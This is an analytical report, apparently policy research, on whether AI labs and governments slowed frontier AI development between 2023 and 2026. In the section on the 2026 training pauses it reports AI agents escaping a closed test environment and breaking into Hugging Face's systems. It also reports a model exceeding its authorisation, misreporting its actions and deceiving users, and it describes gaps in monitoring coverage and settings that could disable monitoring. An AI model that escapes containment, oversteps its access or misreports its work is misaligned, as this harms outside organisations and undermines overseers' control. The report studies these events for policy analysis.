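Doubling the speed of progress means fitting two years of progress into one, and those gains compound. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that use it three times as efficiently, a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so a model developer at double speed would have to achieve an 81-fold gain in one year.

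The July revision excluded a case that some readers would have counted as meeting the threshold. If progress would have slowed to half its usual rate without AI tools, but the tools restore the usual rate, progress is twice as fast as it would have been. Anthropic would not count this case because it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. This definition is defensible, but it also makes the threshold harder to reach.

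Other definitions changed too. In version 3.0, a model crossed the threshold for novel weapons if it could significantly help an expert-backed team make something far worse than COVID-19. Since May 2026, the model has had to be able to substitute for one of a few hundred world-leading specialists, but the weapon need only be comparable to COVID-19. The first change makes the threshold harder to cross and the second makes it easier, so a June finding that a model had not crossed it is not quite equivalent to the same finding in March.

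#### The announcement of November 2026

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR, an outside reviewer, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the research threshold. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. That range is wide enough for a company to conclude in good faith either that its models had crossed the threshold or that they had not.

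On 9 November Anthropic said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called this uncertain. The next day, in an amended prospectus, it told investors that the company had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that the statements are compatible because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the company's overall direction.

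METR's review may have influenced the announcement, which came five days later. Anthropic had seen the review in advance because it had the right to redact confidential material. But Anthropic had already warned in an earlier version of the prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and companies can be sued for misleading investors. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Drafts of the determination from October could show whether METR changed anyone's mind. Without them, the claim that it did deserves low confidence.

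Anthropic became more willing to declare a threshold crossed after the duties became lighter, as one would expect from Karnofsky's argument. But it had also built much more capable systems by then, which would explain the declaration equally well. Under the old policy, reaching this level would have triggered security standards that the company did not expect to meet. Version 3.4 required Anthropic to delay its work only if it judged that one of the conditions about competitors applied.

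### Competitor clauses at other companies

The OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta frameworks compared here, all from 2025, also take account of what rivals do. The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that all three companies had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause, so their restraint may since have become more conditional.

| Framework | How rivals' conduct matters | Limits on relaxing safeguards |
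|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI must confirm the facts, announce the change, avoid meaningfully raising overall risk and stay more protective than the rival |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, February 2025 | Adoption of the safeguards may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones | No comparable list of conditions |
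| Meta's Frontier AI Framework, February 2025 | Meta asks whether its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario | A model counts for less if existing tools already make the scenario possible |

OpenAI's clause is the easiest to check because the company must announce any use of it. But its conditions are less strict than they look. Once a rival has released a dangerous capability without safeguards, a second unprotected model may add little to the overall risk. OpenAI must also stay more protective than the rival, but that would still let it lower its standards to just above those of the least careful company.

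Meta's test has a similar effect without an explicit escape clause. If a competitor's model can already help with an attack, Meta's model no longer makes that attack uniquely possible. This reasoning is sound for one release, but each company that applies it can cite the others' models to justify releasing its own.

### What happens inside the companies

A company's safety framework governs decisions only if someone with power applies it. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and a committee of the board can overrule them. Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs that committee, told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask the company to delay a release, but he declined to say whether it had ever done so.

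At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on each Risk Report and then inform the board. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the decision only when it relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models already pose similar risks. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also covers a review that takes place before staff use a new model internally, a stage that most release reviews took place too late to cover.

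#### The OpenAI board crisis

OpenAI's board had stronger formal powers than almost any safety committee. On 17 November 2023 it dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Within five days Altman was returning as chief executive, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving.

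The evidence that Altman's dismissal was a contest between safety and profit is mixed. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the events for OpenAI, which published a summary in March 2024. According to the summary, the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust and not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the departing directors, said on a podcast in May 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If she is right, the distrust was partly about safety, though not about any particular model.

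The crisis is better evidence about who held power at the company. The board could legally dismiss the chief executive, but it could not sustain that decision against opposition from the staff and the main investor. Employees also had money at stake because they would soon be able to sell shares at a high valuation. Later directors could reasonably conclude that blocking a popular release would be difficult.

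#### Reviews that people bypassed or hurried

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board to approve major releases. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied this and then confirmed it. This is the clearest case of a bypassed review, although Microsoft rather than OpenAI ran the test.

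The journalist Keach Hagey reports a more contested episode in *The Optimist*, a 2025 biography of Altman. Altman reportedly told Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, that the company's lawyers thought GPT-4 Turbo did not need the safety board's review. When Murati asked the senior lawyer, he did not know where Altman had got that impression. This could equally have been a misunderstanding or an attempt to avoid the review.

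GPT-4o was an early test of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that staff had squeezed the safety tests into one week to meet a launch date in May, the day before Google's annual developer conference. Employees had received invitations to the launch party before the tests were finished. One anonymous source said the company had "failed at the process". Another employee thought the tests were adequate but agreed that the schedule had been too tight. OpenAI denied cutting corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

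The accounts agree that OpenAI hurried the tests but do not show that it skipped them. The fixed launch date also makes it doubtful that a worrying result could easily have caused a delay. A 2025 lawsuit by the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, repeats the claim about a single week. This adds little evidence, because their lawyers could have taken the claim from the newspaper.

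#### What court records add

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he helped found, produced sworn evidence about the crisis. In an October 2025 deposition, Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted to remove Altman, confirmed that he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors that accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. He testified that most of the memo's screenshots came from Murati and that he had not checked some of the claims with the people they concerned.

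Sutskever testified under oath, so he very likely did hold this view in 2023, but the accusations could still be false because much of what he knew was second-hand. Musk's lawyers also chose their questions to help a case about OpenAI's change from a non-profit into a business, so the record contains less about particular safety reviews than a reader might expect from its length.

| Claim | Best evidence | What it supports |
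|---|---|---|
| Sutskever told directors that Altman was dishonest | Sworn testimony about a written memo | He made the accusation, but it may not be accurate |
| The dismissal was not about product safety | OpenAI's summary of an outside review | The reviewers' conclusion, without the interviews behind it |
| Altman misinformed the board about safety processes | Toner's public account, not under oath | A first-hand allegation |
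| Microsoft bypassed the joint safety board in India | Microsoft's own confirmation | The bypass took place |
| Altman tried to avoid a review of GPT-4 Turbo | Hagey's reporting | An allegation with an innocent explanation |
| OpenAI hurried the tests of GPT-4o | Staff accounts, partly supported by OpenAI | The tests were rushed, but not omitted |

None of this evidence shows an internal board stopping a release before 2026. Confidential minutes might record such a case, and a board could also have influenced a release by demanding safeguards before approving the model. For OpenAI in 2023 and 2024, the public record indicates that formal reviews existed and that commercial deadlines limited them (moderate confidence). It cannot show how often reviewers changed a model without delaying it.

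## The 2026 training pauses and delayed releases

OpenAI paused training of its most capable models twice between July and October 2026 and abandoned a planned release. Anthropic and Meta also held back some of their work. These are the strongest cases of developers giving something up because of AI risk, since each delay gave rivals time to gain ground.

The first pause followed an incident in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills escaped a closed environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had left off the usual safeguards because it expected the environment to contain the agents, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. The company then reviewed its models' activity more widely, and by late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised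 activity by its agents, The Straits Times reported.

### What the companies held back

Most of the August and early September entries below come from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic described its measures in a post on 31 August, and in mid-September Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, mentioned his company's delay. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for succeeding.

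| Restraint | Scope and length | Trigger and stated reason | What continued | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first training pause, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release; two weeks | The Hugging Face incident and early signs of Astra's hacking ability; OpenAI wanted time to secure its systems | Other research and work on customer products | Stronger isolation and monitoring, though some work stayed paused |
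| OpenAI's hold on its largest planned run | One run for future versions of Astra; until 28 August | The same events; OpenAI wanted more evidence that its models behaved as intended | Smaller training runs and tests | New safety and security requirements were in place |
| OpenAI's slowdown of GPT-6 Astra, announced 7 August | Parts of its development and release; 27 days from announcement to release | OpenAI could not rule out "Critical" cybersecurity capability | Testing and some training | OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient |
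| Anthropic's measures, disclosed 31 August | External cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments; several weeks | They followed cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations | Other model development | Unclear |
| Limits on GPT-6 Astra's cyber features, announced 1 September | Advanced features only for selected testers at first; no fixed end | Astra met the "Critical" threshold | General release of the model | OpenAI planned to widen access for defensive work |
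| OpenAI's second training pause, September | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models; 11 days | An agent in training reached the internet; OpenAI wanted to close the gap and test its defences | Security testing, and work on less capable models | Repairs, and a ban on live internet access in training |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, held back 28 September | One release; permanent | The model exceeded its authorisation and misreported some of its actions | Plans for further training from the same base model | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |
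| Meta's delay, disclosed in mid-September | A Muse model; length unclear | Safety and security concerns | Unclear | Unclear |

News reports disagree about when the September incident happened. NDTV dated it 2 September, but OpenAI's incident report dated it 20 September, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. The Tribune quotes OpenAI as writing in October that it had resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. That means the pause began on 20 September, so NDTV's date is probably a typing error that dropped a zero.

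The full pause may have lasted less than eleven days. OpenAI first stopped the training run in which the incident occurred and "subsequently decided" to pause everything else, so the full pause probably began a little later.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes an earlier, smaller pause. A model built for long tasks had failed in ways that OpenAI's tests had not caught, so the company paused staff access to it and wrote new tests. According to IT Brief New Zealand, OpenAI had restored limited access several weeks before the post appeared, and so probably before the Hugging Face incident. Public pressure cannot easily explain the pause, because the public did not know about the problem.

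### Whether the incidents caused the pauses

Both of OpenAI's training pauses came after an incident, and the company spent them fixing what had gone wrong.

Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then separated its test environments more strictly from the internet and expanded its monitoring. Mia Glaese, the company's head of research, told reporters that these measures were meant to prevent another such incident, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents*.

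In September, OpenAI said the pause would last until it had confirmed the gap was closed and tested its defences further. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of its training systems, and they found flaws in almost every service that still had a limited connection to the internet. The company then fixed the flaws and tightened its network restrictions.

We are therefore highly confident that the incidents caused the two training pauses. Deliberation may still have mattered, because a company without thresholds or monitoring might have responded to the same incidents with a quick repair.

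### Whether earlier deliberation prepared the response

The delay to GPT-6 Astra is the best evidence for this second explanation, because Astra played no part in the Hugging Face incident. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in its Preparedness Framework. A model meets that threshold in either of two ways:

- It can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help.
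- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from a general instruction.

OpenAI's framework required the company to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company had first published the framework in 2023, so staff had a rule to apply when the test results came in. The same day, they began monitoring all use of Astra with tools.

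OpenAI also changed the model before releasing it. In the company's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and they measure behaviour only under test conditions, but they are evidence that it used the time to make substantive changes to the model.

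OpenAI might have delayed Astra even without the framework. The Hugging Face incident was only weeks old, and few executives would have wanted to release a model that was even better at hacking without extra checks. The framework probably influenced which safeguards Astra had to have and when OpenAI declared a problem (moderate confidence). Nobody outside the company can say how many days the framework added, because OpenAI missed no announced release date.

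The framework explains the training pauses less well. OpenAI wrote that recent events called for a "broader approach" than the framework offered. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that most of the document dated from 2023, when many of its risks were still theoretical. Before July, the company had not monitored every training run that used tools, and it wrote its new security requirements in the weeks after the incident. If it had been following an existing plan, it would have had to devise fewer new measures.

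In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the outside group METR examined the risk of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI acting against their developers' wishes. OpenAI had therefore taken part in an organised discussion of the general problem four months before July, but its defences still had serious gaps.

OpenAI's August rules were more specific. A likely breach of a critical security boundary would trigger an alert, and staff would have to pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. When an agent reached the internet on 20 September, the automatic stop failed and staff ended the run two and a half hours after the alert, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. If the 30-minute rule applied, they took five times as long as it allowed. The monitoring detected the problem,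 but the procedure did not yet work as written.

### Lawyers, staff and investors

OpenAI had other reasons to be careful. It was preparing to go public, and several senior safety staff had recently left. Andrew Freedman, who leads the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without a pause. A company whose agents break into another firm also risks lawsuits and investigations.

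These motives are hard to separate from the incidents. An incident may lead to a pause because it alarms the researchers or the lawyers, and the pause would come at the same time in either case. Messages from OpenAI's lawyers or its advisers on the share sale could show which concern mattered more.

The timing of the announcements is weak evidence that publicity was not the main motive. OpenAI seems to have disclosed its two-week pause only after it ended, whereas a company seeking credit for caution would have had reason to announce it at the start. OpenAI also waited until 23 October to disclose that training had resumed on 1 October. That delay may have spared it criticism for restarting so soon, but it also gave software makers time to fix flaws that OpenAI had found in their products. Legal and reputational concerns probably contributed to the pauses, but the evidence does not show how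 much.

### Why OpenAI paused more than Anthropic

Four days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic said it did not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report. Comparing the two companies' decisions helps to test the explanations.

Both companies were preparing to sell shares, so the stock market alone cannot explain why one paused more than the other. A general culture of caution cannot explain it either, because Anthropic had the stronger reputation for caution.

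The incidents differed, however, because OpenAI's agents had escaped from a closed environment, while Anthropic had accidentally given its models internet access during tests. A company can correct a wrong setting more quickly than it can rebuild a failed containment system. Anthropic later halted external cyber evaluations and paused some training environments, which was a more limited response suited to its narrower problem.

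The companies' policies differed too. OpenAI's framework still required a slowdown when a model might be "Critical", while Anthropic had dropped its pause commitment in February. Either the incidents or the policies could explain why the companies acted differently, so we can't tell from these two cases which mattered more. A third developer that had a serious escape but no rule about slowing down would be a better test.

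OpenAI's pause also fits poorly with the strictest form of the competition explanation, since its main rival said at the time that a pause was unnecessary. But a company can accept a delay of a few weeks if it expects to stay near the front. In September OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra, which came from its largest training run yet and used more than 100,000 specialised chips, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

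#### The release that OpenAI abandoned

OpenAI gave up more when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what it had done (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reported that the model also deceived users more than its predecessor did. The September training pause did not cover Astra.

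This decision is weaker evidence of concern about catastrophic risk than it first appears, because OpenAI could have made the same choice purely to protect the quality of its product. Customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports its work. According to Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Sam Altman described the decision as part of the "normal course" of business. Jain also described a trade-off in which a model that stays strictly within its permissions may give up too easily.

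Mowshowitz thought the decision left Anthropic with a clear advantage among the most capable models. He proposed that Anthropic hold back its own largest models until the end of the year, unless a rival caught up. Anthropic had made no such promise, and by 9 November it had released Claude Mythos 5.2. OpenAI's restraint evidently did not lead its closest rival to stop releasing models.

Meta's delay is even weaker evidence. Zuckerberg cited it while suggesting that the industry did not need a general slowdown, so he had a reason to present Meta as already careful enough. Without test results or an earlier schedule, outsiders cannot tell whether safety concerns determined the release date.

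### How much the pauses changed

OpenAI's two training pauses lasted about 25 days in total, roughly a seventh of the six months requested in the 2023 pause letter. OpenAI chose the conditions for resuming and decided for itself when it had met them. It restarted its largest run on 28 August, and 23 days later an agent reached the internet despite the new controls. OpenAI had assumed in its safety argument that this could not happen.

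One reply is that length is a poor measure. Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, called the August pause a positive sign and argued that pacing means giving a company enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, rather than setting a fixed delay. If a flaw takes ten days to repair, a six-month pause would add little unless the company also found other flaws in that time.

Some changes also outlasted the pauses. OpenAI will not resume training the model involved in the September incident. Since October it has trained frontier models without live internet access, a policy it restated on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). This may not hinder the company much, because it says that training does not require the live internet (Engadget, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). OpenAI built an offline collection of web pages for its agents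 to use instead.

OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. Experts put the computing cost of investigating the Hugging Face incident at $4 million to $15 million, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Delays to research probably cost OpenAI more, but it has not published a figure.

The reply refutes the claim that the pauses were only for show, since OpenAI accepted costs and changed its practice. It does not address the complaint that OpenAI judged itself. Freedman said that how long such efforts last and how strong they are would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify a model's behaviour from inside the company.

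OpenAI has accepted part of that criticism. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, it wrote that developers should have to document why a frontier reinforcement learning run is safe before continuing it. Its guidelines include measures such as tamper-proof records of what agents do. But they cover only reinforcement learning, as The Indian Express noted in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, and OpenAI called a full safety case an aspiration. The company resumed training three days after publishing the guidelines. If it published its documentation for that restart, with sensitive details removed, outsiders could check whether it had followed the guidelines.

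### The calls to pace the frontier

In July, employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". By August, Axios reported that all the frontier companies had adopted the word "pacing" and signed the letter. If pacing means what Toner says it does, it is a much looser demand than the 2023 letter's, because nearly every developer can claim to be giving itself enough time.

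OpenAI used the word "pacing" in the title of its August announcement, which shows that the idea had reached the company. This is weaker evidence of influence than California legislators' use of wording from an expert report, because "pacing" does not specify what a developer must do. The letter and the Hugging Face incident also came in the same month, so their effects cannot be separated by timing.

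Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a more detailed proposal on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, with three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally. Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk posted that "Dario is right".

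Amodei had called for outside testing before the July incidents. His June essay proposed mandatory tests by qualified third parties and a government agency able to block dangerous models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The incidents may have persuaded him to voluntarily offer a version of what he had wanted governments to require.

There is little sign that the essay slowed anyone down. OpenAI's second pause began eight days after Altman endorsed the essay, but OpenAI attributed the pause to a new incident. METR found in November that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, but much of the acceleration came before the essay, so the finding does not show that the company ignored its chief executive's advice. To test whether it did, METR would have to measure Anthropic's speed again over a later period.

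### What the outside evaluators can see

Anthropic began to carry out its promise 33 days after the essay. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR was receiving access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

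Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, but it can require METR to remove narrowly defined details. METR can publicly object to a removal without revealing the removed details. Other evaluators have weaker rights. For example, SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

OpenAI had already tried a smaller arrangement, in which METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to the company between 21 July and 11 August, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Staff accompanied the visitors, who used computers that stayed in the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators had agreed to publish only a broad summary and could not independently disclose what the company removed.

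METR's main findings appeared in October. It estimated that OpenAI's monitoring could cover only 75% to 94% of the activity of its more powerful internal agents, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. METR also found two settings that could switch off monitoring for new agents. These results describe the system on or before 21 July, when OpenAI was already starting to expand it.

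The pilot began on the day OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face break-in. Such a visit must have taken some time to arrange, so the companies and evaluators had probably planned it before the admission. OpenAI announced its expanded monitoring a week after the visit ended and later said the findings had helped strengthen it. The review may therefore have changed some safeguards, but there is no sign that it caused the training pause.

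On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. It presented them as a way to keep its promises under the White House accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that they lacked the employee-level access Altman had promised in September. By December, then, Anthropic had largely carried out its commitment with one evaluator, while OpenAI had carried out a weaker version.

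Developers still choose who evaluates them, and an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to stay on good terms with them. On 14 October, METR proposed that companies allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly and disclose the limits on access. These changes would help, but evaluators without power over training or release can only inform the people who decide. Developers have promoted outside evaluation partly as a way to improve safety without slowing down, which may explain why they adopted this part of Amodei's proposal first.

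### Whether the companies can slow down together

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have planned a joint standards body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Mowshowitz reported in September that they intended to form it by early 2027. Shared standards could reduce the competitive disadvantage of holding back an unsafe model, provided rivals had to meet them too. But a standard for testing or security, like the White House accord, would not by itself limit the speed of AI development.

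American antitrust law may be one obstacle to a stronger agreement. It generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit output, and a joint promise to delay new models might count as such an agreement. That could explain why the companies have preferred standards and outside evaluators to a common limit on training, although competition would explain it too. Legal advice from the negotiations could show whether antitrust law stopped a deal the companies wanted or gave them an excuse to avoid one.

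## Government decisions under international and commercial rivalry

If antitrust law prevents AI companies from agreeing on a common limit, a government could impose one. A president or minister can act faster than a legislature, because an executive order or an export licence needs no vote. A successor can cancel either just as quickly, as happened to the most ambitious American order on AI risk.

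### The 2023 executive order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, after about a year of organised discussion. The White House published principles for AI in October 2022, and the federal standards agency NIST issued a framework for managing AI risks in January 2023. Biden's administration met company heads in May, and companies made the first voluntary commitments in July. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, also described a less formal influence, telling the Associated Press that Biden found more to worry about after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film in which the villain is a rogue AI.

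The order's strictest rule covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Their developers had to tell the government about the training, how they protected the model weights and the results of their safety tests. Biden imposed this without a new law by using the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. Companies had promised in July to share safety information, and the order made part of that promise mandatory. It probably made developers disclose more than they otherwise would have (moderate confidence), but it did not require any of them to slow down.

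The Republican Party's platform of July 2024 promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI. Trump did so on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, in a single document that cancelled dozens of Biden's executive actions. He did not tell officials to review what agencies had done under the order until three days later. We can therefore be highly confident that the revocation resulted from the election and not from a new assessment of AI risk.

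| Product of the order | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Reporting duty for developers of the largest models | Ended; officials never finished a 2024 proposal for quarterly reports |
| US AI Safety Institute, which carried out parts of the order | Survived; the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 |
| Rules on federal agencies' own use of AI | The White House replaced them in April 2025 but kept chief AI officers and some safeguards for high-impact uses |
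| NIST's guidance on generative AI | Survived as voluntary guidance |
| Screening of orders for synthetic DNA | Trump told officials in May 2025 to revise or replace the framework |
| Pilot scheme giving researchers access to computing power | Survived |

The threshold of 10^26 operations also outlasted the order. Wiener used it in SB 1047 about three months after Biden signed the order, and it appears again in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act. Such a specific number is unlikely to recur by coincidence, though later drafters may have copied one another rather than the order. The threshold's reuse is an example of the slow influence that Weiss described.

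In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary system for government review of frontier models before their release. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes this as an apparent reaction to the models' cybersecurity risks. The new system shares one of the cancelled order's aims but lacks that order's legal force.

### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

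The names of the four summits already suggest how their purpose changed.

| Summit | Main results |
|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a declaration on frontier risks and backed a scientific report |
| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 | Companies made their safety promises; ten countries and the EU agreed to link their safety institutes |
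| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | About 60 signatories endorsed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI; the United States and Britain refused |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | Governments endorsed a declaration on sharing AI's benefits; developers promised usage data and tests in more languages |

At the Paris summit, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. The Chinese developer DeepSeek had released a model close in capability to the leading American models weeks before, and France was using the summit to attract investment. Competition therefore explains part of the change. But many governments at the later summits had no frontier developers and mainly wanted access to the technology. In a foreword to the report by Bengio and colleagues, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, ties AI safety to inclusion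 and to fair access to computing power and data.

#### Which institutions lasted

Britain created a task force on frontier AI months before the Bletchley summit and renamed it the AI Safety Institute that November. The summit raised its profile, but the government would probably have had a similar body anyway. The British and American institutes both outlasted the governments that founded them, and both dropped "safety" from their names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute days after the Paris summit. The institutes probably survived the move away from the broader language of safety because any government wants to know whether a model can help with a cyberattack or a weapon.

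The British institute also helps run the *International AI Safety Report*. As the summits grew broader, the report dropped bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, which its first edition had covered. The 2026 edition deals only with risks at the frontier of AI.

#### Whether governments acted on the report

There is no well-known case of a government citing the report as its reason for a decision. The British and Indian ministers praise it in their forewords, but neither mentions a law, budget or licence that it changed. Both had reasons to praise it, since Britain provides staff for it and India was about to showcase it at its summit.

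The International AI Safety Report's findings may have reached governments through the experts who worked on it. Rishi Bommasani and Scott Singer, who co-wrote California's 2025 report, helped write the international report's 2026 edition, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar reviewed it informally. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the international report, also chaired one of the groups that drafted Europe's Code of Practice. But these experts would have held much the same views without the report, so its own contribution is hard to isolate. Confidence that it changed any particular decision should be low, although a report that makes no recommendations might influence decisions without leaving much evidence.

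### The decision to sell H200 chips to China

Export licensing decisions are better documented. Developers need advanced chips to train frontier models, and the United States has restricted China's access to these chips since 2022. Chris McGuire's *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia’s H200 Chips to China*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, quotes the policy's aim as keeping "as large of a lead as possible" over China in AI.

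On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to "approved customers" in China in return for a 25% surcharge. The administration had first offered the weaker H20, and China had told its companies to stop buying it (Albergotti, 2025, *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China*). In January the Commerce Department began to judge each H200 licence application separately instead of presuming refusal. Among the conditions listed in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half of what American customers bought for domestic use, an outside US laboratory had to test the chips, and buyers had to follow export rules.

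#### Security deliberation

Trump decided to let Nvidia sell H200 AI chips to China after weeks of discussion with advisers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Wins Trump’s Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025) adds that officials considered the views of national security hawks. The officials' options ranged from selling no AI chips to selling everything to overwhelm Huawei, Nvidia's Chinese rival. Trump reportedly concluded that selling the H200 carried a lower risk because Huawei already offered AI systems with comparable performance.

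McGuire disputes that reasoning, saying the H200 is better than any chip Huawei plans to make for at least two years. The two comparisons could both be accurate, since Huawei can link many weaker chips into one powerful system. But McGuire also argues that Huawei can produce only a small fraction of the computing power Nvidia can, and that three million H200s would at least triple what China could add in a year. If he is right, comparing single systems badly understated how much the sale would increase China's computing power.

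The account of the Huawei comparison also comes from one unnamed person, who described it after the announcement. Officials could have settled on the comparison later as a justification.

#### Lobbying

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for the sale for months and was close to Trump. That same winter, Nvidia persuaded Congress to drop the Gain AI Act from the annual defence bill. The act would have given American buyers first claim on advanced chips. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that the White House backed Nvidia's effort. Senator Jim Banks, who sponsored the measure, says Nvidia spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to oppose it.

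The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* mentions a reported $25 million gift from Nvidia towards the White House ballroom. Representative Gregory Meeks says the gift came months before the approval. That timing would fit a bribe, a gesture of goodwill or a coincidence, so it is weak evidence by itself.

#### Which cause mattered more

The terms of the sale suggest that both lobbying and security mattered. Nvidia got permission to sell an older chip, with a surcharge and a cap, but lobbying alone should have won it permission to sell its newest chips with few conditions. The surcharge would be hard to explain by security alone, because taking a quarter of the money doesn't make the chips less dangerous.

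Lobbying probably led officials to consider the sale (moderate confidence). Deliberation about security may have determined which chip Nvidia could sell and on what conditions, but the evidence for this is weaker. Officials seem to have discussed military and commercial advantage, and neither published account mentions the danger of losing control over AI.

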